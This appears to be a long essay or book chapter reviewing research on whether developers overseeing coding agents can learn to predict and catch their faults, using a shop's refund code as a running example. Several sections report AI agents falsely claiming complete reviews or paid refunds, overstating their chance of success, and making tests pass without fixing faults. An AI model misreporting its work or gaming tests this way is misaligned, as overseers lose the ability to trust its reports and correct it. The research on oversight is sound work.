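AI researchers have more experience building AI systems than any other overseers. If that experience made people good at prediction, AI researchers should at least be able to predict the results of research like their own. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of research ideas that had the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Twenty-five experts predicted which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments that were already published.

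On pairs from research on language, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An AI system that the researchers had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, scored 64.4% on the same questions.

Despite the experts' result, AI researchers may still know something about what will work. Published ideas have already been through a good deal of selection, so choosing between two of them is harder than choosing between a good idea and a bad one. Predicting which method wins on a benchmark is also a different task from predicting what an agent will do to a payment system. The AI system's score suggests that the descriptions contained some valid cues that the experts had not learned to use. A researcher may test a few dozen ideas in a career, while the system had learned from thousands of pairs with known outcomes. This fits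 the view that feedback teaches prediction better than building does, although the learner here was a machine.

An agent's engineers know the software around the model because they built it, just as a control panel's designers know its diagram. This software determines what the model receives and which tools it can call, so the engineers can say in advance that an instruction from the start of a long session may no longer be in the model's input by the end. But they can also write this knowledge down for other people. Kieras and Bovair taught the equivalent knowledge about their panel in only 19 minutes to people who had not built it.

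The engineers who train the model also know what the training rewarded, which may help them make some rough predictions. For instance, if training rewarded code that passes tests, the agent might make a test pass without fixing the underlying fault. An overseer can learn what was rewarded from a sentence in the documentation, if the company publishes that information.

The engineers who trained the model can't make more specific predictions much better than anyone else can. They chose the data and the training method, but they can't work out from those choices how the model will handle a timeout in one particular shop's refund code. To find out, they have to run the agent and look at what it does, which the shop's developer can also do. Even then, they need some knowledge of payments, not just of the model, to see that the retry code can pay a customer twice.

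## Can people judge work they have not done themselves?

The person who reviews the refund change has to know something about payments, but it is less clear whether they have to learn it by writing payment code. If so, developers who let an agent write the code will understand it less well than developers who write it by hand, and will miss more of its faults. In several experiments from 2026, researchers assigned some people to work with AI help and others without it, then compared what they had learned. The researchers did not ask anyone to catch faults in an agent's work, so the experiments test the idea only indirectly.

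### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio helps a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used it before, but all wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been programming for seven years or more.

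Half the developers had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Both groups had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the other was to write a function that looked up records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, say what code did and explain the ideas behind Trio.

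The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference in raw scores was 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, so the published figures don't quite agree. The difference between the groups' average scores was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the people with it. A gap this large would be unlikely if the assistant made no difference (p = 0.010).

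The assistant did not save much time. People who used it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code-reading questions. This is worrying for oversight, because a reviewer has to notice that code is wrong and work out why. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and each type made up only part of a short quiz, so this result is less certain than the overall one.

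Long experience did not make up for the missing practice. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including seven or more years of programming. Similarly, the members of Naur's group B could program well but did not know the compiler they were changing.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what the developers would have known after months of using Trio at work. They also had less reason to learn than an employee would, because they received a flat fee and might never need the library again. In two early trials, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform for the main experiment and watched screen recordings.

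### Six ways to use the same assistant

The recordings also showed that people used the assistant very differently. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
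| Conceptual questions | 7 | Asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Growing reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | 4 | Had the assistant check or fix their code again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This may suggest, but does not establish, that AI does no harm to people who ask good questions.

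The table cannot show that, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Developers who already understood this kind of programming may have preferred to ask about ideas, and those who were struggling may have kept asking for repairs. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of another is also unfair, since the better half of the group without AI would have scored above 67% too. The highest score comes from only two people. The patterns are best treated as suggestions for new experiments in which researchers tell people how to use the assistant.

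Both the top row and the delegation row describe people who got their code from the assistant, but the two people in the top row went on to ask about it. If their result holds up in a larger group, a person might learn to understand code they haven't written, as long as they work at it.

### Code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant and expected an agent to do more harm because it leaves people with even less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot by having 54 computer science students build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each edit. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

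The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately. All the students then had to answer twelve questions about their own programs without looking at them, apart from any snippets in the questions. Nobody had told them to expect the questions.

| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
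| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the second type of question, so the agent group could barely recognise the code it had just submitted. It was also much worse at saying what parts of the code were for.

But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the closest of the four to an overseer's job. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves. The first explanation is not very convincing, since both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. Each student also answered at most three such questions, so the study could have missed a real difference.

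Students who scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand understood their programs better, whichever AI system they used. With the chatbot, they also built better games. With the agent, weaker students submitted games about as accurate as stronger students' games but understood them less. A manager who looked only at these games could not have told which students understood their code.

Careful reviewing might have helped. The seven students who sometimes accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who sometimes let edits through just by sending the next request averaged 62%. But the careful reviewers had also done better on the quiz beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

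### Why the second task is hard to interpret

In the last part of the experiment, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own games. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, give the two players' symbols different colours and add a reset button. The agent was no longer available, so everyone used the chatbot.

The agent group did about four percentage points better, which may well be chance. It also started with games that worked better, and a working game is easier to extend than a broken one, so the result does not show that the group's weaker understanding did no harm.

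Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the two effects separately. The better starting code raised the agent group's score on the second task by about 18 percentage points, while the poorer understanding lowered it by about 20. The effects nearly cancelled out, which would explain why the groups' scores were so close.

The estimate for understanding is the less certain part of this explanation, because the researchers could randomly assign who got the agent but not who understood their code. Students who understood it well may also have been more motivated, which could have helped them with the second task. The model adjusts for the quiz they took beforehand but not for motivation. Giving everyone the same program to extend would remove the difference in starting code, but students would no longer be working on programs they had produced.

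The shop faces the same trade-off with its refund change. The agent may write better code than a hurried developer would, but the developer may know that code less well when something goes wrong.

### What people remember two days later

Understanding could also fade faster when an AI system did the work. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues tested this in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) with 55 students who were in or just after their first programming course. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used web search without AI features.

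The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the search group. The students then answered ten open questions about programming ideas and the details of their own solutions. The ChatGPT group scored 41% straight after the task and 39% two days later, while the search group scored 53% and 52%. Neither group forgot much, so the difference arose while the students were working. By the second test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the search group.

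The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the work, an average of 16 minutes against 24. They may have learned less because they spent less time thinking about the problems, and not because of anything particular to AI. The researchers deliberately did not adjust for time, since saving time is part of what the tool does. They also cite an earlier experiment in which AI help improved beginners' Python code and had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Memory for one's own code is also a rather narrow measure, since a reviewer who has the refund change open on the screen doesn't need to remember it word for word.

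*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles instead of code so that earlier training would matter less. The 124 participants put six objects in order by following five rules. They first solved some puzzles alone. They then worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, during which some participants could ask a simulated AI system for help. Finally, they all solved more puzzles alone. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and reduced the point they could earn for the puzzle by a fraction.

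In the final round, people who had earlier had easy access to help were as accurate as people who had never had any, but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. They also improved less on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, though this difference was significant only by a looser statistical standard than researchers normally use.

Wu and colleagues measured how much of the 20 minutes each person spent working alone before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer tended to improve more, while the number of requests they made was unrelated to improvement. Participants again chose how long to try alone, so this might reflect persistence more than practice. The association was also small, with about 1.5% better accuracy in the final round for each extra minute of working alone.

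### Directing an agent without a coding job

Evidence from ordinary use seems to contradict these experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One of its questions is whether people who don't write software for a living can get an agent to do it for them.

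An AI model read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from details such as file names, vocabulary and any legal or financial documents. It had instructions not to assume that someone was a programmer just because they were programming, and it could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic did not interview or test these people.

The model also rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script for checking accounts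 must enforce and notice a case the script gets wrong.

A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or a clear statement from the user that the work was right.

In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. When partial successes were included, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to giving directions or because they more often tell Claude that they are satisfied.

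Success was more strongly related to expertise in the task than to occupation. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, while everyone rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions of similar type and value, in the same month and subject, with the same broad kind of user. The gap was proportionally larger when something had gone wrong, for instance when a test had failed or the user was frustrated. Novices reached verified success in 4% of those sessions and experts in 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of those sessions without any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

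These results suggest that people can direct a coding agent without being programmers if they understand reasonably well what the work is for. But they provide little evidence about whether those people can find the agent's faults. If the shop's refund change passed every test and the developer saved it, the session would probably count as a verified success, even though the code could pay customers twice. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to the code afterwards. Balepur's experiment shows how both findings can be true, since weaker students finished the game about as well as stronger ones when they had an agent, but understood it less.

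Anthropic's measures have other weaknesses. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert. Occupation is also a poor guide to task experience, because a manager may have spent ten years as a programmer, and a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent may have taught themselves to code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people believe anyone can use it.

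The accountant is a good example of the value of task experience. They have probably checked accounts by hand many times, so they would know what the script must do, and they lack only experience of writing code. The finance manager in the refund job is in the same position. They would probably notice if a partial refund returned the wrong amount of tax, because they have worked out such refunds themselves. They would be much less likely to think of the double payment, which rarely happens when people issue refunds by hand.

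### Watching is not practising

In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) report six experiments on learning by watching, with 2,225 people. The more often people watched someone perform a skill, the more confident they became that they could do it too. But when they tried throwing darts, doing the moonwalk or playing an online game, they did no better than if they had not watched. A developer who oversees agents might also expect to pick up the skill by watching, since much of the day is spent looking at finished work.

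The researchers found that repeated watching taught people which steps to take but not what those steps feel like. People who had watched a juggler became less convinced that they had improved after they held the pins themselves. In the study *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people who watched a single video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one, though the video taught them practically nothing about how to do it.

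Watching may also affect how people judge somebody else's work. In experiments from a conference poster (Wald, 2020), people who had watched a successful performance 20 times judged another person's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once. Trying the skill themselves made them less harsh. These experiences seem to have changed how strict people were more than how well they could tell good attempts from bad. An overseer who has only seen an agent succeed might likewise be too hard on a colleague who codes by hand.

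Watching can still help people learn. In *To observe or not to observe peers when learning physical examination skills*, students who watched one or two others do a physical examination before trying it themselves performed better than students who went first or practised alone. A full examination involves many steps in a set order, and watching seems to help students remember them. Darts depend much more on how the movement feels. Code review is probably somewhere in between. By watching an agent, a developer could learn that refund code usually has a retry step, but might not learn how to tell whether a particular retry is safe.

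The findings about confidence may apply less well to programmers. Students who used Balepur's agent rated their understanding of their code lower than students who used the chatbot rated theirs, and across both groups, students who gave themselves higher ratings tended to score higher. Shen and Tamkin's participants also reported learning less when they had used AI, although they were asked after a hard quiz that may have shown them what they didn't know. Balepur's students seemed to know that they understood less when they used the agent, but most still preferred it.

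### Tracing, explaining and writing

If watching is not enough, an overseer might still learn to read code well without learning to write it. Research on how reading and writing code are related in beginners separates tracing code, which is working through it step by step to find out what it will do, from explaining it, which is saying in plain words what it does as a whole.

The refund change shows why a reviewer needs to trace code as well as explain it. A developer might explain the retry code by saying that it repeats a refund request when the first one fails. That makes the code seem correct, but following one refund through the program exposes a fault. The first request reaches the card processor, which pays the customer, but the reply gets lost. The program treats the missing reply as a failure and sends the request again, so the processor pays the customer a second time.

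*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (2008) analysed an exam that students took after one semester of programming. Students who were better at tracing or explaining code tended to be better at writing it. Lister, Fidge and Teague repeated this research in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, at a different university and with students learning Python.

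These correlations could mean that people learn to read code by writing it, as supporters of hands-on experience might argue, but they may also arise because able or hard-working students do well at everything. The researchers were interested in the possibility that students learn to trace and explain code before they learn to write it, though others have found a different order. If tracing does come first, a person could learn to trace code well enough to review it before being able to write much. Tracing also suits the prediction view, because students can write down what a program will do, run it and immediately find out whether they were right.

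These were beginners answering short exam questions, whereas the refund change covers eleven files. Tracing all of it would take far too long, so the reviewer has to know which few lines are worth tracing. A beginner who traces perfectly might spend the afternoon on the staff screen and never get to the retry code.

### Writing code and fixing errors

People who work without AI write more code, but they also run into more errors and have to fix them. Either experience could teach them to find faults. If people learn this by writing code, overseers will have to keep writing it, but if they learn it by fixing errors, overseers might learn the same thing by repairing code that somebody else wrote.

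Shen and Tamkin's recordings suggest that producing the text matters little in itself. Some participants with the assistant pasted its code, while others typed it out by hand. Those who typed took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. However, copying code, unlike composing it, doesn't require deciding what comes next.

Encountering errors may matter more. The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, only two had worked without AI. Some errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works. For example, Python gave a warning when a developer did not tell the program to wait for a function that required it. To get rid of the warning, the developer had to understand an idea that later came up in the quiz. Working through such errors would help explain why the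 gap was widest on the debugging questions.

People do not seem to learn just from encountering an error. The four people who repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code scored lowest, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions encountered many errors, solved them without the assistant and scored 65%. The groups were small and people chose their own methods, but we would expect this difference if people learn by working out the cause of an error. However, the two people who scored 86% are evidence against this explanation, because they mostly learned by asking questions about code the assistant had written.

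Writing a program may instead give people familiarity with that particular program. Balepur's chatbot group recognised its own code almost every time and knew what its parts were for, but was no better at predicting what a change would do. This familiarity could help the shop's developer find the right file quickly when a refund fails, but it might not help the developer notice in advance that the retry code is unsafe.

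No experiment described here varied the two separately. To do that, researchers could have one group find and fix faults in somebody else's code on their own, a second group write the same program from scratch, and a third read a correct version. Everyone would then review new code with planted faults. If the repair group caught as many faults as the writing group, with no more false alarms, overseers could practise on broken code without having to write everything themselves.

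Everyday work with an agent offers little of that practice. Coding agents usually run the tests themselves, read the error messages and correct the code before they hand it over. When the refund change reaches the developer with every test passing, the agent has already fixed the errors the developer might have learned from.

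## What people learn from working with agents, and what gets in the way

A developer who uses a coding agent every day sees it finish hundreds of jobs. The developer can learn from those jobs when to trust the agent only if they offer valid cues and prompt, clear feedback. Anthropic can see how its customers' habits change as they use Claude Code, and the changes look encouraging at first.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

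Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

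Anthropic thinks these users have changed how they oversee the agent. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users have also learned when to step in, that would support the prediction view, because they learned it just by using the agent.

But the figures could look like this even if nobody had learned anything. Each one pools everyone who reached a given number of sessions, so people who gave up early count at the start and not at the end. Suppose 100 people begin using the tool, and 20 approve everything automatically from the first day while the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share using automatic approval will rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The people who reached 750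 sessions were certainly unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so these people had averaged about five sessions a day.

Tasks and products also change. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more human input. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, manual approval was still Claude Code's default at the time, so some users may just have found the setting that turns it off. Since the switch to auto mode, a high rate of automatic approval has been an even weaker sign of experience.

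Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions would then increase even if the number of objections stayed the same.

The biggest gap is that nobody measured whether the interruptions were right, and an interruption rate is no better a measure of skill than an approval rate. Anthropic did have Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. At most a few of these groups involve catching a mistake, and a user who adds missing context may be making up for a vague request.

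Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent could explain the drop. But without knowing which interruptions were needed, it would be odd to count more of them as a sign of skill among customers and fewer as a sign of progress among staff.

Surveys also leave it unclear whether using agents makes people more willing to delegate. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that almost all heavy users of agents were comfortable delegating substantial coding work and many of the decisions in it, while most non-users would hand over only small, well-defined tasks. Heavy users may have learned what agents can do, or people who trusted agents from the start may have become heavy users.

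### Expecting an agent to fail where a person would

People have expectations about agents before they use one, and many come from dealing with other people. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some first-time users thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they described only the first, as they might with a new colleague. The agent treated that step as the whole job.

In another experiment, reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

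Expectations like these work well for colleagues, because someone who can design a payment system can almost certainly add up an invoice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people extend this reasoning to language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

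For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. A program could partly predict the changes that did occur. People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, if a model failed an easy question about colour, people were likely to reconsider whether it could answer a hard one about chemistry, but success on the easy question made little difference.

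This is reasonable, but models often fail questions that are easier than, or similar to, ones they answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle, but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

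A more capable model can give worse results if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model discovers its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

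How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. If avoiding a wrong answer matters α times as much as using a right one, a person should rely on the model only when their belief b that it is right satisfies

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

The person needs to be 50% sure when α = 1 and 95% sure when α = 19. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers fitted people's expectations at different thresholds. GPT-4 came first at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, but last at 99%, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, moved from last at 50%, with 0.466, to first at 99%, with 0.392.

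The gap at 99% is small, and the researchers used a program trained on people's judgements in place of the people themselves. The models are also several generations old. More importantly, participants saw only one answer before they judged the next question, so the study covers an overseer's initial expectations, not what the same person would expect after a few hundred corrected predictions. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may change as they get to know these models.

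### Long explanations and confident agents

An overseer who doesn't know whether an answer is right may judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They showed 301 people a language model's answers to specialist or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

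The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People who read the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. If their ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, these scores correspond to a sensitivity (d') between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 2.1 for the careful reviewer in the invented payment example.

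A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. They were a better guide to whether an answer was right than the text users saw, and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. The AUC for that judgment was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]."

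The wording was more useful, since people gave lower ratings when a model wrote that it was not sure. Among cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate. Few participants knew much about the specialist subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A payments developer judging payment code would know more about the subject.

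An agent can greatly overestimate its chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate this chance before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs. A developer may therefore learn more by asking an agent to find problems in its change than by asking whether the change is ready.

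### Work that the agent did not do

Bad cues matter more when overseers don't soon find out what actually happened. The agent often writes the first account of its own work, and that account may be false.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on 12 models a set of files to review. The five jobs included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files together were short enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers used the agent's log to determine which files it had read, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found nowhere else.

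| What happened | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |
| All reviews | 1,140 | 100% |

These figures suggest that an agent's claim to have completed a review is weak evidence that it did. Only 366 reviews were complete, so at least 409 of the 775 claims of completeness, or 53%, were false. An overseer who knew only the overall completion rate would put the chance that a review was complete at 32%, and reading such a claim should raise that to 47% at most.

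The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

Models differed in how often they reported that a review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 did so in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-sol in 3 of 59. Someone used to a model that usually mentions skipped files will be misled when another model doesn't mention them. Agents may skip less in ordinary jobs with fewer files. An AI model sorted the agents' reports into the last three groups, so some may be in the wrong one, but the counts of files the agents looked at came straight from the logs. A developer could check the same logs, though most of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed hardly watched the agent at work.

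False reports are also common in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has paid a $686 refund when the database shows no such payment. Of the 9,876 simulated conversations Advani examined, 1,730 ended in failure. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline jobs and 47% of the failed retail jobs, but in 3% of the failed telecom support jobs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani says it would take more settings like this to show that the checking caused the difference.

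Most claims of success were nevertheless true. The agents completed the task in 8,146 conversations and falsely claimed to have done so in 616. If they claimed success every time they achieved it, about 93% of these claims were correct. Someone overseeing such an agent would find that they can nearly always trust its claims, which makes it harder to learn from the 7% that are false.

The conversations did contain valid cues. A simple program that had learned which words and phrases go with false claims scored an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Five AI models that Advani used as judges scored no higher than 0.65, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Steyvers's participants might well make the same mistake. The program learned from known outcomes, and Advani did not test whether people given those outcomes could learn the same cues.

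### When a new version arrives

An overseer who has learned where an agent fails may have to learn it again when the developer updates the agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The next version is right 98% of the time, but it makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

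They tested the idea with an online game in which people decided whether objects were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could instead pay for the correct answer and earn nothing on that object. Someone who always accepted the advice would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

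Players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, because the correct answers were random. But they saw the result after every decision, and their scores improved until they levelled off. This is some of the clearest support for the prediction view, because the players had no experience building systems and could not gain any experience with the task. They did have immediate, reliable feedback and a simple pattern to find, which overseers of coding agents usually lack.

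Halfway through the 150 objects, some players got a new version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time, up from 80%. These players did better if the new version made mistakes only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. If it also made mistakes on new kinds of objects, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. Their scores later stabilized again as they learned the new pattern.

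Bansal and colleagues also measured how much of a system's good performance survives an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The researchers retrained simple statistical models on 25 times as much data. The new version of one model, which predicted deaths in hospital, was better overall. But its compatibility with the old version was only 0.40, meaning it got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Few updates to an agent are likely to be that disruptive, and the researchers did not study language models. Still, a new version of the shop's agent could handle timeouts correctly but start making rounding errors in partial refunds. A developer who had learned to check the retry code would then be looking in the wrong place.

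### Judging whether the agent helped

Few researchers have asked people to predict an agent's results and then checked the predictions. In the best-known test of developers' judgement about AI, developers estimated how much time it saved them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task.

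The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of 38%, and economics experts 39%.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one, even though they were wrong about whether AI helped. Their estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

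Feedback may explain the difference. A developer finds out how long each task took, but never how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Years of work can therefore improve estimates of how long tasks take while barely improving estimates of how much time AI saves. The developers' speed with AI didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the code editor most of them used, though that is a short time to learn.

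The slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

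METR thinks the real savings were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some from joining. Other developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

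The follow-up does not compare developers' beliefs with METR's measurements again, so it is unclear whether developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them. If AI now saves them 20% of their time, their old belief has become true because the tools improved. METR (2026) has since surveyed people about how much AI speeds them up, but warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

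For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors did write down their expectations before the test. They estimated how likely an agent was to produce acceptable research papers and whether it would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. The prediction view recommends this habit, but the study covered only two research projects, far too few to show whether any of them predicted well.

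It might be easier to predict whether an agent will succeed at a particular kind of task than to judge the agent in general. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) suggests that developers look at an agent's record on tasks of similar difficulty, because an overall score doesn't show where the agent tends to fail. This sounds sensible, though the study did not test whether it improves developers' predictions. The approach also requires enough known failures of each kind, which one developer may not have.

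### Twelve failures in three months

Suppose the shop's developer delegates 200 tasks a month to an agent, and 4% of the finished changes contain a fault. That makes 8 faulty changes a month. Half of the faults ever come to light, and the shop switches to a new version of the agent every three months. The number of failures the developer can learn from before the agent changes is

200 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 3 = 12

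Twelve failures in 600 tasks are not much to learn from, especially if they have several different causes. The developer would also count every undiscovered failure as a success, and so conclude that the agent fails 2% of the time when the true rate is 4%.

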